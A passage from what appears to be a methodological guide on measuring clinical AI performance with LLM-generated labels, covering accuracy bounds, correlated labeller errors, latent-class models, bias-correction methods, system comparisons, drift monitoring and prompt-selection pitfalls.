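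3. **Find the lowest sensitivity.** The system cleared 950 scans that the LLM labelled positive, and all 950 could be real bleeds. The system could also have cleared the 100 bleeds that the LLM missed. It would then have missed 1,050 of 2,000, for a sensitivity of 47.5%.
4. **Find the highest sensitivity.** The LLM's positive labels include 1,900 bleeds, but the system flagged only 1,850 of those scans, so it missed at least 50. If it flagged all 100 bleeds that the LLM missed, its sensitivity is 97.5%.
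5. **Find the specificity in each case.** The system cleared 17,200 scans. If 1,050 of them show a bleed, it correctly cleared 16,150 of the 18,000 patients without one, or 89.7%. If only 50 do, it correctly cleared 17,150, or 95.3%.

In general, let D be the estimated number of true positives, of which the LLM finds T and misses M. Then:

lowest sensitivity = [max(0, T − LLM positive and system clears) + max(0, M − both negative)] / D

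highest sensitivity = [min(T, both positive) + min(M, LLM negative and system flags)] / D

Sensitivity and specificity rise and fall together here, because each additional bleed among the cleared scans means one more missed bleed and one fewer correctly cleared patient. A report that paired the lowest sensitivity with the highest specificity would therefore describe a case that the data rule out.

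The calculation so far treats the LLM's error rates as exact. If the hospital knows only that the LLM's specificity is between 94% and 96%, it should calculate the bounds for each value in that range and keep the lowest and highest results. The tested system's sensitivity could then be anywhere from 42% to 100%. Sampling error adds about three percentage points at each end even when the LLM's error rates are known exactly. Obradović provides code for confidence sets that account for both kinds of uncertainty.

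Bounds can be much narrower when the reference standard gives few false positives. Obradović reanalysed a study of the BinaxNOW rapid COVID-19 test in 460 people with symptoms. The rapid test was positive in 99 of the 117 people with a positive PCR result, an observed sensitivity of 84.6%. Obradović assumed from earlier research that PCR detects 90% of infections and gives no false positives, so the 117 positive results implied 130 infections. The rapid test was positive in only five people with a negative PCR result, so it detected between 99 and 104 of the 130 infections. Its true sensitivity was therefore between 76% and 80%, at or below the 80% that the FDA required for emergency authorisation.

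In the bleed study, the LLM's 900 false positives account for 45 of the 50 points between the bounds, and its 100 missed bleeds account for the other five. If the LLM's specificity were 99%, the bounds would be about 82% and 96%. At a prevalence of 1% and a specificity of 95%, they would be 0% and 100%. *Biomarker validation with an imperfect reference* (Emerson, Waikar and colleagues, 2018) also reports that such bounds can be tight or very wide, depending on the data.

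### Limiting how much the errors overlap

Researchers can narrow the bounds by assuming a limit on the correlation between the two systems' errors among patients with the same true status. A correlation of 0 means the errors are independent. The next table uses the same limit for patients with and without a bleed, and only its last row allows negative correlations.

| Highest correlation allowed | LLM false positives that the system also flags, at that correlation | True sensitivity | True specificity |
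|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 of 900 | 95% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 141 of 900 | 89% to 95% | 94% to 95% |
| 0.2 | 249 of 900 | 82.5% to 95% | 94% to 95% |
| 0.3 | 370 of 900 | 75% to 95% | 93% to 95% |
| No limit | Up to 900 of 900 | 47.5% to 97.5% | 89.7% to 95.3% |

Even with a modest correlation of 0.2, the true sensitivity could be 12.5 points below the figure for independent errors. The hospital can't estimate the correlation from its own table, because that requires knowing which patients have a bleed. It would need expert labels from a similar hospital that uses the same system, or a convincing argument about how the errors arise.

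Sometimes researchers have reason to expect a large overlap in errors. Obradović formalises this as a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference standard is wrong about a patient, the tested system is at least as likely to be wrong as right. This is plausible for two COVID-19 tests that use swabs from the same place, since both will fail if the swab picked up no virus. In the bleed study, assuming this tendency for missed bleeds lowers the upper bound on sensitivity from 97.5% to 95%. Assuming it for false positives as well lowers the bound to 72.5%. If the errors were actually independent, the true sensitivity of 95% would lie far above that bound, so making a doubtful assumption can do more harm than reporting wide bounds.

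Some clinical AI studies already test how an imperfect reference standard affects their results. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of stroke-detection software, recalculated the software's accuracy for nine combinations of reference sensitivity and specificity, then for 50,000 random draws of the two error rates, discarding draws that produced negative patient counts. This is good practice, but every calculation assumed that the reference standard's errors were independent of the software's. In the bleed study, a one-point change in the LLM's specificity moves the corrected sensitivity by about nine points, while dropping the independence assumption allows a 50-point range of values. A sensitivity analysis should vary both the LLM's error rates and the dependence between its errors and those of the tested system.

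### Adding a second labeller

A second LLM may add little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as judges on 400 pairs of answers. Each judge was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. By the team's formula, the three judges gave about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) similarly reports that nine judges gave as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average.

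A different kind of labeller can help reduce shared errors, but not always. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and smaller open-weight ones, although the smaller models were much less accurate. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLMs and a different type of judge model. If the tested system is a bleed detector, a follow-up scan or discharge diagnosis may be a better second source than another LLM reading the same report.

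If researchers know the second labeller's error rates, they can calculate a second set of bounds. The true value must lie within both sets, even if the two labellers share errors. The second labeller can be the same LLM with a stricter prompt. Suppose the stricter prompt has a specificity of 99% and a sensitivity of 85%, and its labels match the system's results as often as independent errors would predict. The bounds on the system's sensitivity are then 72% and 96%, less than half as far apart as before. They are narrower because the stricter prompt produces fewer false positives, so choosing a prompt carefully may help more than using a panel of similar LLMs.

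*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) extends this reasoning to judges whose error rates nobody has measured. Its method finds every evaluation logically consistent with the judges' answers, including those in which the judges share errors.

### Labelling only the disagreements

Having experts label only the cases where the LLM and the tested system disagree saves time, but methodologists usually advise against this approach, known as *discrepancy analysis*, because it gives biased results. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019) report this advice in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of 209 articles on evaluating tests without a complete or perfect reference standard.

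The bias comes from errors that the LLM and the system share. Suppose each has 95% sensitivity and specificity, and each makes half of its errors on the same scans as the other. They disagree on 1,000 of the 20,000 scans, and the experts find 100 bleeds among them. Both are also wrong on another 500 scans, which no expert reviews because the two agree. If the study counts every agreement as correct, the system appears to have 97.9% sensitivity and 97.4% specificity.

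The LLM's error rates can be used to remove this bias. Its positive labels include 1,900 bleeds. The experts found 50 of these among the scans the system cleared, so the system must have flagged the other 1,850. The LLM missed 100 bleeds, and the experts found that the system had flagged 50 of them. The system therefore detected 1,900 of 2,000 bleeds, the correct 95%. This correction works however much the LLM's errors overlap with the system's, as long as the LLM's published error rates apply to the hospital's scans.

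If reliable error rates are unavailable, the experts also need to label a random sample of the cases where the LLM and the tested system agree. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues think existing versions of this approach have not been shown to remove enough of the bias. However, if the researchers record each case's chance of selection, they can use the reweighted estimators of Zou and colleagues, which require no assumption about shared errors.

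### Latent-class models

A *latent-class model* estimates the prevalence and the error rates of several tests at once, without knowing any patient's true status. The classic version, from *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980), uses two tests in two populations with different prevalences. Each population gives a two-by-two table with three independent proportions, so there are six proportions from which to estimate six unknowns: two prevalences, two sensitivities and two specificities. A hospital could apply this method to scans from its emergency department and its outpatient clinic, with the LLM and the tested system as the two tests, and would need no expert labels.

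Hui and Walter tried their method on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and tine tests, using data from a school district and a sanatorium. They estimated sensitivities of 96.6% and 96.9%. A separate study of 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis had found 97.0% and 96.7%. This comparison supports the sensitivity estimates but does not test the specificities.

The method assumes that the tests' errors are independent. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests with "unrelated bases", such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their own example, the Mantoux and tine tests, does not fit that description well. As Obradović notes, Vacek argued in 1985 that these two tests may be wrong about the same patients because both measure a reaction to tuberculin. The method also assumes that each test has the same error rates in both populations. This may not hold for an LLM.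 For example, the one that read admission notes had different measured specificities at two health systems.

With six proportions and six unknowns, no data are left to test these assumptions. If the LLM and the tested system share half their errors, as in the previous example, Hui and Walter's method gives both a sensitivity and specificity of about 97.4% instead of the true 95%, yet the model fits both tables perfectly.

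Adding tests does not fully solve the problem. Three tests produce eight possible combinations of results, which give seven independent proportions, but a model with one prevalence, six error rates and a shared-error term for each pair of tests in each of the two patient groups has 13 unknowns. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* points out that the data cannot determine all of them. The problem is worse with only two tests in one population. In *Comparative diagnostic evaluation of real-time PCR and culture for detecting pathogens*, many solutions fitted the same table, and the model's answer depended on its starting values.

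Bayesian versions supply the missing information through prior beliefs about each test. *Community-acquired pneumonia identification from electronic health records* used one to assess four algorithms for labelling health records, first assuming that their errors were independent and then allowing some pairs of algorithms to share errors. Keddie and colleagues recommend allowing for shared errors even when researchers are unsure whether any exist. In their simulations of five tests on 500 patients, models that wrongly assumed independence gave biased estimates, and their intervals contained the true values too rarely.

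This advice is sound, but researchers still have to choose a form for the shared errors. The simulations generated shared errors in the same form that the models used, so they do not show what happens when that form is wrong. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on schistosomiasis diagnosis, reports that data from ten or fewer tests are rarely enough to tell two common forms apart, even though the two give substantially different estimates. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues cite similar findings that models with different forms each fit the data well but give different estimates of the tests' accuracy. Emerson and colleagues call such assumptions "strong and unverifiable".

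A latent-class estimate can therefore be one scenario in a sensitivity analysis, but it should not replace the bounds. The remedy suggested in the schistosomiasis paper is to apply a perfect reference standard to some of the patients. The nearest equivalent for the hospital is to have experts label some of its scans.

### What wide bounds are good for

Obradović proved that the data and the LLM's error rates cannot by themselves narrow the sensitivity range of 47.5% to 97.5%. A hospital may reasonably find that range too vague to act on, but a study that reports only the corrected figure of 95% has the same data and adds an assumption about how much the errors overlap. Some conclusions do not need that assumption. In this example, the specificity is between 89.7% and 95.3% however much the errors overlap.

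The LLM labelled 950 scans positive that the system cleared. If the errors are independent, only 95 of these are real bleeds, while the lower bound assumes that all 950 are. The hospital needs to find out how many are real bleeds because the claim of 95% sensitivity depends mainly on that number, and radiologists can check it.

Suppose the radiologists read a random 100 of the 950 scans and find ten bleeds. The 95% interval for the share with bleeds is 5.5% to 17.4%, or about 52 to 166 bleeds among the 950. The system and the LLM may also have both missed up to 100 bleeds. The system's sensitivity would then be between about 87% and 97%, and a one-percentage-point error in the LLM's specificity would change either bound by only about the same amount. If the hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 90%, the radiologists could read all 950 scans. If they found 95 bleeds, the range would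 narrow to 90–95%.

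## Comparing two systems or following one over time

A hospital choosing between two bleed detectors may care more about which one is more sensitive than about the exact sensitivity of either. Scoring both against the same LLM labels does not necessarily make the LLM's errors cancel out, even if all errors are independent.

The running example has 20,000 head CTs, 2,000 of them with bleeds, and an LLM with 95% sensitivity and specificity. Detector A also has 95% for both, and Detector B has 92% sensitivity and 85% specificity.

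| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 95% | 92% |
| Scans it flags among the LLM's 1,900 correct positive labels | 1,805 | 1,748 |
| Scans it flags among the LLM's 900 false positives | 45 | 135 |
| Observed sensitivity | 66.1% | 67.3% |

Detector B misses more bleeds than Detector A but appears more sensitive because it raises more false alarms. When the LLM also wrongly labels one of those cases as a bleed, the study counts the false alarm as a detected bleed.

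An LLM judge may also grade one system's answers more accurately than another's, because each system writes its own answers. Suppose a hospital's old and new chatbots both answer 80% of questions correctly, and the judge is again more lenient with the new one's longer answers. Its sensitivity is 90% for the old chatbot and 95% for the new one, and its specificity is 70% for the old and 50% for the new. The old chatbot then scores 78% and the new one 86%, although they are equally accurate.

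### How a shared validation sample adds bias

Fiedler proposes measuring this problem with *ΔJ*, the judge's Youden's J on one system's answers minus its J on the other's. Here J is 0.45 for the new chatbot and 0.60 for the old one, so ΔJ is −0.15.

A hospital that already has expert grades for the old chatbot may want to use the same error rates for both. When it subtracts one Rogan-Gladen result from the other, the judge's specificity drops out and only J remains:

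estimated difference = (new chatbot's score − old chatbot's score) / J

Dividing the false gap of 8 points by 0.60 widens it to 13 points, so the correction makes the comparison worse. If J were 0.30 and the judge's error rates differed between the chatbots by the same amounts, the correction would widen the gap to 27 points.

Fiedler derives the general formula. If θ is the new chatbot's true accuracy, the bias in its corrected result is:

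bias = (θ × difference in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × difference in specificity) / J

Both differences are the judge's rate for the new chatbot minus its rate for the old one, and J is the value for the old chatbot. In the example, this gives (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.20) / 0.60, or about 13 points.

The formula also shows that a comparison can be biased even when ΔJ is zero. If the judge's sensitivity is five points higher for the new chatbot and its specificity is five points lower, J is the same for both chatbots, but the bias is more than eight points. Researchers should therefore also compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

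Switching to PPI++ does not solve the problem. Fiedler shows that PPI++ can use one system's labels to correct another system's score without bias only if its weight is 1/J, and with that weight it becomes the Rogan-Gladen correction.

### A test with known answers

Fiedler also tested these methods in a comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, published in May 2026. The two models answered 1,290 maths questions and 717 biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark has an answer key, so the true difference between the models was known. A random third of the questions formed the validation sample.

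Fiedler based the shared correction only on the labels for Qwen's answers, as a team might if it were using Qwen and considering replacing it with Gemma. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points with 95% intervals, when Mistral Large was the judge.

| Method | Maths | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Uncorrected | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
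| Rogan-Gladen, shared validation sample | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate samples (twice as many labels) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++, separate samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |

Gemma was better at biology, but the uncorrected and shared estimates both put Qwen clearly ahead. The other judge produced the same reversal, with estimates of −11.5 and −21.8 points. Mistral Large's J values were a clear warning sign, at 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's, which is little better than guessing.

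In biology, PPI++ correctly identified the better system but overestimated the gap threefold, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. PPI++ relies mostly on the validation labels when J is this low, so the error probably arose because the validation sample happened to favour Gemma.

The maths result is more worrying because the diagnostics looked acceptable. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for ΔJ included zero. The two models were practically tied, yet the uncorrected and shared estimates again put Qwen ahead, with intervals that excluded zero. An interval for ΔJ that includes zero can also include values large enough to create a false winner. Comparing sensitivities would have shown the problem more clearly here, since the judge accepted 89% of Gemma's correct answers and 95% of Qwen's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

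Errors can also cancel by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large as the judge had a J below 0.2 and greatly overrated both models, but its uncorrected estimate of the difference between them was +2.5 points, against a true difference of +2.6. A team that saw only this comparison might have trusted the judge in later comparisons.

These are exam questions, so they do not show how often clinical judges are this uneven. A mismatch also matters less when the judge is more accurate. The Mayo Clinic's judge had a J of about 0.85 on its virtual assistant's answers, so sharing its error rates would multiply a mismatch by only 1.2.

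### False and hidden differences despite good agreement

In the essay example from Arawjo, ratings from a panel of six LLMs had "substantial" agreement with human ratings but showed a false difference between topics. The example imagines a careful researcher analysing real data. The researcher uses LLMs from different companies, gives them sample ratings from separate essays, and checks their scores by having two people who do not know the topic rate 30 random essays per topic.

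Because the agreement is good, the researcher analyses the LLM scores alone. Three of the six pairs of topics differ significantly, even after adjustment for multiple comparisons. When Arawjo uses the 120 human-rated essays to correct the scores with PPI, the difference between topics is no longer significant (p = 0.31).

Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 random selections of essays for people to rate. The corrected analysis produced a publishable false finding in 3.7% of them, the same share as an analysis using human ratings alone. The uncorrected finding would have appeared every time, because it does not depend on which essays people rate.

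A biased judge can also hide a real improvement. In a simulated example, Arawjo compared two versions of a tool that writes feedback after practice job interviews. The new version was better by 1.5 points out of 25 but wrote shorter feedback, and the judge gave longer feedback higher scores. The judge's scores showed no difference between the versions (−0.08 points, with an interval of −1.15 to 0.98). After a correction based on 15 human ratings per version, the new version scored 1.43 points higher (0.53 to 2.32). A hospital could similarly miss an improvement in a summarising tool whose new version leaves out padding.

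### How to compare systems

Each system needs its own validation results. For bleed detectors, one set of expert labels is enough, because whether a scan shows a bleed does not depend on the detector. The hospital runs both detectors on the validation scans and corrects each result with PPI. For chatbots, experts have to grade each chatbot's answers. Arawjo recommends choosing questions at random and grading every system's answers to them. The experts should not know which system wrote which answer.

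Comparing the systems on the same cases also narrows the uncertainty range. Suppose experts grade two chatbots on 1,000 questions each and find that 85% and 80% of the answers are correct. If the chatbots answered different questions, the range for the difference would be about ± 3.3 points. If they answered the same questions, with only the first correct on 70 and only the second correct on 20, the range would be about ± 1.9 points.

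The calculation has to keep these pairs together. Fiedler does this with a paired bootstrap:

1. Redraw the validation cases at random, allowing repeats, and keep all systems' results for a case together.
2. Redraw the test cases in the same way.
3. Recalculate each system's corrected result and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the uncertainty range.

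For studies with fewer than 100 cases, where Arawjo found most bootstrap intervals too narrow, his software corrects a paired t-test instead.

Comparing many systems increases the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist. Eight systems make 28 pairs, and 28 independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false difference about 76% of the time. Arawjo recommends the Šidák procedure, which widens each interval so that together they have 95% confidence. With three comparisons, each interval needs a confidence level of 98.3%, and with 28 it needs 99.8%. Researchers need the same adjustment if they search through several subgroups or metrics for a difference.

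If J is low for either system, or the judge's error rates clearly differ between them, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for a method that gives a more convenient answer. Researchers could report each system's range and say that the data do not show which is better. With enough expert labels, they could also compare the systems on those labels alone.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) suggest a rule for reusing a correction that requires less labeling. Researchers label a small sample from each new system or time period and test whether the corrected scores are right on average. If not, they either make a new correction or do not report a performance level. In a benchmark of five systems, the test correctly rejected the old correction for a system that gave deliberately unhelpful answers. The true grades in that benchmark came from another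 LLM, GPT-5, so the result does not show how well the test works with grades from human experts.

Passing the test is weak evidence when the sample is small. For the judge in the earlier chatbot example, which disagreed with experts on 12% of answers, 30 labels would measure the average error only to within about 12 points. The test would usually miss a five-point bias, which is large enough to change the result of many comparisons.

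### Following a system after deployment

Monitoring compares a system's current performance with its earlier performance. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools have a monitoring plan, and names the scarcity of true labels as an obstacle. The interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found that hospitals fairly often compare AI results with radiology reports by hand. LLM labellers make this comparison possible for every scan, but their errors can create false trends.

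Suppose the hospital starts sending routine outpatient scans to its bleed detector, and prevalence falls from 10% to 5%. The detector and the LLM both still have a sensitivity and specificity of 95%. Chavoshi and colleagues found in simulations that lower prevalence makes a larger share of the LLM's positive labels wrong.

| Per 20,000 scans | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|
| True bleeds | 2,000 | 1,000 |
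| Bleeds the LLM labels positive | 1,900 | 950 |
| False positives from the LLM | 900 | 950 |
| LLM-positive scans that the detector flags | 1,850 of 2,800 | 950 of 1,900 |
| Observed sensitivity | 66.1% | 50.0% |
| True sensitivity | 95% | 95% |

The ordinary 95% intervals, about 64% to 68% and 48% to 52%, don't overlap, so the drop looks real, and the hospital might lower the detector's threshold unnecessarily.

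The reverse error, missing a real decline, is more dangerous. If prevalence rose from 5% to 10% while the detector's true sensitivity fell from 95% to 71%, the observed sensitivity would stay at 50%. The hospital would see no change, even though the detector had gone from missing one bleed in 20 to missing more than one in four.

In the first scenario, the share of scans that the LLM labels positive falls from 14% to 9.5%, which suggests a change in prevalence if the LLM's error rates are stable. The corrected-sensitivity formula then gives 95% in both periods, but at 5% prevalence a one-point error in the LLM's specificity shifts the result by about 19 points. The hospital therefore needs new expert labels before it decides whether the detector has changed.

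Overall agreement between the detector and the LLM is steadier but less informative. In the table's example, it is 90.5% in both periods. If, at the lower prevalence, the detector missed 25% of bleeds instead of 5%, agreement would fall by less than one percentage point.

This matters for the Assess-AI registry, which, according to the ACR, reports agreement rates and compares them with national benchmarks and similar facilities. How a hospital compares can depend on its patients and reporting style as well as its AI system. Sites can examine the scans on which the AI and the LLM disagree, as DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* describes. Reviewing only these scans helps explain individual errors but misses those that the AI and the LLM share.

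Changes in radiologists' habits can also create a trend. In the study by Flanders and colleagues, radiologists could see the detector's result while writing their reports. If they rely on the detector more over the years, their reports will agree with it more often, and its measured performance will rise without any real improvement.

### When the LLM changes

A new version of an LLM is a new measuring instrument, so its results may not be comparable with those of the old version. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version updates of LLMs that grade essays. All five changed how strictly the LLM graded, and four measurably changed its agreement with human graders. The changes went in different directions, even within one company's models, so a hospital cannot assume that newer versions are stricter or better.

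Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found a more serious failure when they gave research proposals to old and new versions of three models. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote specific comments about each one, so a reader who checked only the comments would not have noticed the problem. The same model did not have this problem when it reviewed code, so a hospital has to test a new version on its own task.

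They propose a check of about 200 LLM calls on cases of known quality before any switch:

- If more than half the scores are identical, or the LLM barely separates good cases from bad ones, do not use the new version.
- If it ranks the cases differently, beyond the variation between repeated runs of one version, keep the old version or rescore all the cases.
- If the scores have only shifted up or down, recalibrate them.

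The exact thresholds are conventions that Zhang and Yang chose after seeing some of their data. The rule about identical scores also suits rating scales better than yes-or-no labels. Most labels for a rare condition should be negative, so for bleed reports the hospital should compare the two versions' sensitivity and specificity instead.

Companies can also update an LLM without announcing it. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes keeping a fixed set of human-labelled cases and regularly having the current judge regrade some of them. A change in the tested system cannot affect these old cases, so if the judge's grades move away from the human ones, the judge has changed.

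Checking for such a change too often with an ordinary test causes false alarms, because each check is another chance for one. In Li's simulations, a test repeated after each new grade gave a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a method that resembles a series of bets that the judge has changed. If the judge has not changed, the bets are fair, and the chance that a stake of 1 ever grows to 20 is at most 5%, however often someone checks.

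The method needs enough labelled cases. With 200 fixed cases and one regraded for every five new ones, it detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 fixed cases and one regraded for every 20 new ones, it detected the switch in only four of 60 runs on chatbot answers and four of 60 on summaries.

A fixed set cannot reveal every problem. If radiologists adopt a new report template, the LLM may make more mistakes on current reports while labelling the old ones as well as before. The hospital needs both the fixed set and fresh random samples, and should revalidate in these situations:

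| Event | What may have changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New LLM version, prompt or setting | The LLM's error rates | Test it on the existing validation cases and a fresh sample, then use it to relabel earlier periods |
| New version or threshold of a bleed detector | The detector's accuracy and the errors it shares with the LLM | Run it on recent scans that experts have labelled |
| New version of a chatbot | Its accuracy and the judge's error rates on its answers | Have experts grade a random sample of the new answers |
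| New hospital, patient group or report template | Prevalence and the LLM's error rates | Label a fresh random sample |
| Unexplained change in the observed result or the share of positive labels | Any of these | Check the fixed set first, then label a fresh sample |
| No known change | The LLM or the patients, gradually or without notice | Regrade the fixed set continuously and label a small random sample at set intervals |

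Relabelling earlier periods with the new LLM removes the jump caused by the change of version, but each period still needs a correction for the new LLM's errors. If the old reports are no longer available, the hospital should end the old trend line at the change and start a new one.

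## Including variation between prompts, runs and clinicians

Repeating a study could give a different result even if the tested system stays the same. The LLM may label a case differently on a second run, another team might choose a different prompt or LLM, and other clinicians might disagree with the original experts about the right labels. A validation exercise with one run, one prompt and one set of expert labels cannot show how much each of these differences affects the result.

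### An audit of judges on German clinical texts

Pakull and colleagues examined all three sources of variation in an audit published in November 2026. Their judges were six open-weight models, which a hospital can download and run on its own computers. The texts came from a German university hospital:

| Texts | Judge's task | Who supplied the reference labels |
|---|---|---|
| LLM summaries of radiology, pathology and surgery reports | Score each on seven criteria | Three or four clinicians |
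| LLM summaries of nursing documentation | Score each on ten criteria | At least four raters |
| 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by an LLM | Choose the better one on five criteria | Four clinicians |
| 710 sections of LLM-written letters to cancer patients | Say whether the section contains an error | Two oncologists |

The team tried four configurations: the clinicians' rating criteria as written, the criteria with detailed rules, the criteria with worked examples, and a majority vote of three models. They ran each judge three times.

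In the patient letters, the judges' sensitivity for major and critical errors ranged from 13% to 90%. Both extremes came from the prompt with detailed rules, so the difference is due to the choice of model. MedGemma, the only model with extra medical training, had the lowest sensitivity. The judge with 90% sensitivity also raised many false alarms and had the lowest overall agreement with the oncologists.

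Swapping the two discharge summaries in a pair reversed 17% to 34% of the LLM judges' choices. Showing every pair in both orders balances out this effect but does not remove the judges' preference for LLM-written text. Clinicians preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of comparisons, while one of the better judges preferred it in 66.3%.

The team then replaced the expert panel with a judge that had agreed well with it on each type of task:

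- The rating category changed in 57.2% of cases (95% interval 48.5% to 64.8%).
- The winner changed in 41.7% of paired comparisons (26.9% to 58.4%).
- The judge missed 10.2% of the major and critical errors (5% to 18%).

Some ratings would also change if a second panel of clinicians replaced the first, and on the nursing summaries most judges made errors no larger than the audit's benchmark for human raters. But the judge's errors mostly went in one direction, so averaging would not cancel them out. The judge rated the report summaries 1.31 points too high for succinctness and the nursing summaries 1.05 points too low for thoroughness.

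These figures come from German texts at one hospital, so they are not estimates for LLM judges in general. The audit also left out commercial models, which may do better, because European privacy law restricts sending patient data to outside servers. On the other hand, the team chose the replacement judges using the same expert labels it then compared them with, so a judge chosen in advance might have changed even more decisions.

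### Repeated runs

In the error-detection task, repeated runs of the same judge disagreed on 6.5% to 10.3% of sections on average, depending on the judge. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two small OpenAI models score answers to 29 questions 50 times. Differences between runs on the same question accounted for 44.7% of the variation in scores, so answers that score 8 and 9 in single runs may not differ in quality.

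Run variation matters much less for an average over many cases. In the earlier chatbot example, an LLM judge graded 2,000 answers and accepted 84% of them. If two runs gave different verdicts on 10% of the answers, most of the changes would cancel out, and run variation would add about ± 1 point of uncertainty to the overall score. If the changes are independent across answers, the ordinary confidence interval already includes this variation.

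Averaging several runs can still make a corrected result more precise. In the chatbot example, averaging three runs for each answer would raise R², the squared correlation with the experts' grades, from 0.24 to about 0.32 and narrow the PPI++ range from ± 3.7 to ± 3.5 points. The labels in the validation sample also need to be averaged over three runs, because otherwise the sample would measure the errors of a different labelling procedure. Fixing the random seed makes the labels repeatable but does not make them more accurate.

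Researchers also need to check that each repeated run produces a new response. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) found that 99.8% of the repeated judgments in one experiment were initially exact copies, because the service had saved the first response and returned it again. A team that missed this would conclude that its judge was almost perfectly consistent. In Anand's audit of papers that used LLM judges to compare systems, about one in five reported whether the evaluation had been repeated.

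### The choice of prompt and model

A prompt's effects do not average out across cases the way random differences between runs do, because the same prompt is used for every case. In the German audit, the judge with the highest sensitivity found about 80% of errors with the basic prompt, 90% with detailed rules and 65% with worked examples. Worked examples raised another model's sensitivity by almost 17 percentage points, so a prompt that improves one model's sensitivity may reduce another's.

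The choice of model can matter even more. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven LLMs scored the same texts, and only 34.4% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the texts. *CyclicJudge* (2026) examined scores on MindEval, a benchmark of simulated therapy sessions. Differences in how strictly the judges scored produced about ten times as much variance as differences between scenarios or between repeated sessions.

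Anand gives a formula for the error variance when several judges score several systems on the same items:

error variance = a/items + b/judges + c/(items × judges) + d/(items × judges × runs)

Here *a* is the variation in the systems' relative scores between items, *b* is the variation between judges, *c* is the variation specific to one judge on one item, and *d* is the variation between runs. Adding items reduces every term except b/judges. On questions from MT-Bench, a general chatbot benchmark, the smallest difference that could be reliably detected with a single judge was 0.63 points on a five-point scale with 30 questions, and still 0.54 with 80.

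The formula is for comparisons between systems. A study that reports one system's score also has to allow for the judge's overall strictness, which cancels out in a comparison only when the judge is equally strict with every system. The size of *b* also depends on the task. It was almost zero when Anand's judges chose the better of two answers instead of scoring each one, but a system then won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first.

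If experts label a random sample and the LLM labels it with the same prompt as the other cases, PPI++ removes that prompt's average bias from the result. Another prompt would then give the same corrected result apart from random error, although a better prompt would give a narrower range. Adding prompt variation to the corrected result's range would therefore count the same error twice. Prompt variation belongs in the range for an uncorrected score, or for a claim about how the judge performs with prompts in general.

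*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) measures how much an LLM judge's scores vary between versions of a prompt, which requires no expert labels, and treats variation below 10% as acceptable. A judge that passes this check can still be inaccurate, because it may make the same mistake with every version.

### Choosing the prompt after seeing the results

Suppose researchers try ten prompts on the 1,000 validated head CT reports, of which 900 show no bleed. The LLM's true specificity is 95% with every prompt, but some prompts score higher by chance. If the prompts' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will appear to have a specificity of about 96.1%.

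The ordinary 95% interval around this figure would miss the true value in about 22% of studies instead of 5%, because it assumes that the prompt was chosen in advance rather than picked as the best of ten. Entering a specificity of 96.1% into the corrected-sensitivity formula then gives the bleed detector a sensitivity of 86% instead of the true 95%. The error would be smaller if the prompts failed on the same reports.

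This is the *winner's curse*, and it is why *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) also recommends keeping the validation cases separate from those used to choose the prompt. If labels are scarce, researchers can use the method in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). They stop searching for prompts and fix a shortlist, then repeatedly split a fresh set of cases into two parts, one to weight the prompts and the other to measure performance. The average over all the splits, reported with a bootstrap interval, estimates the performance of the whole selection procedure rather than that of a single prompt that may have scored well by chance.

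The problem is worse if researchers choose the prompt that gives the conclusion they want. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science with 18 LLMs and several prompts. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination of LLM and prompt produced a statistically significant result. These tasks were not clinical, but a clinical team that tries many combinations has the same freedom. Correcting every result does not help if the team publishes only the one it likes best.

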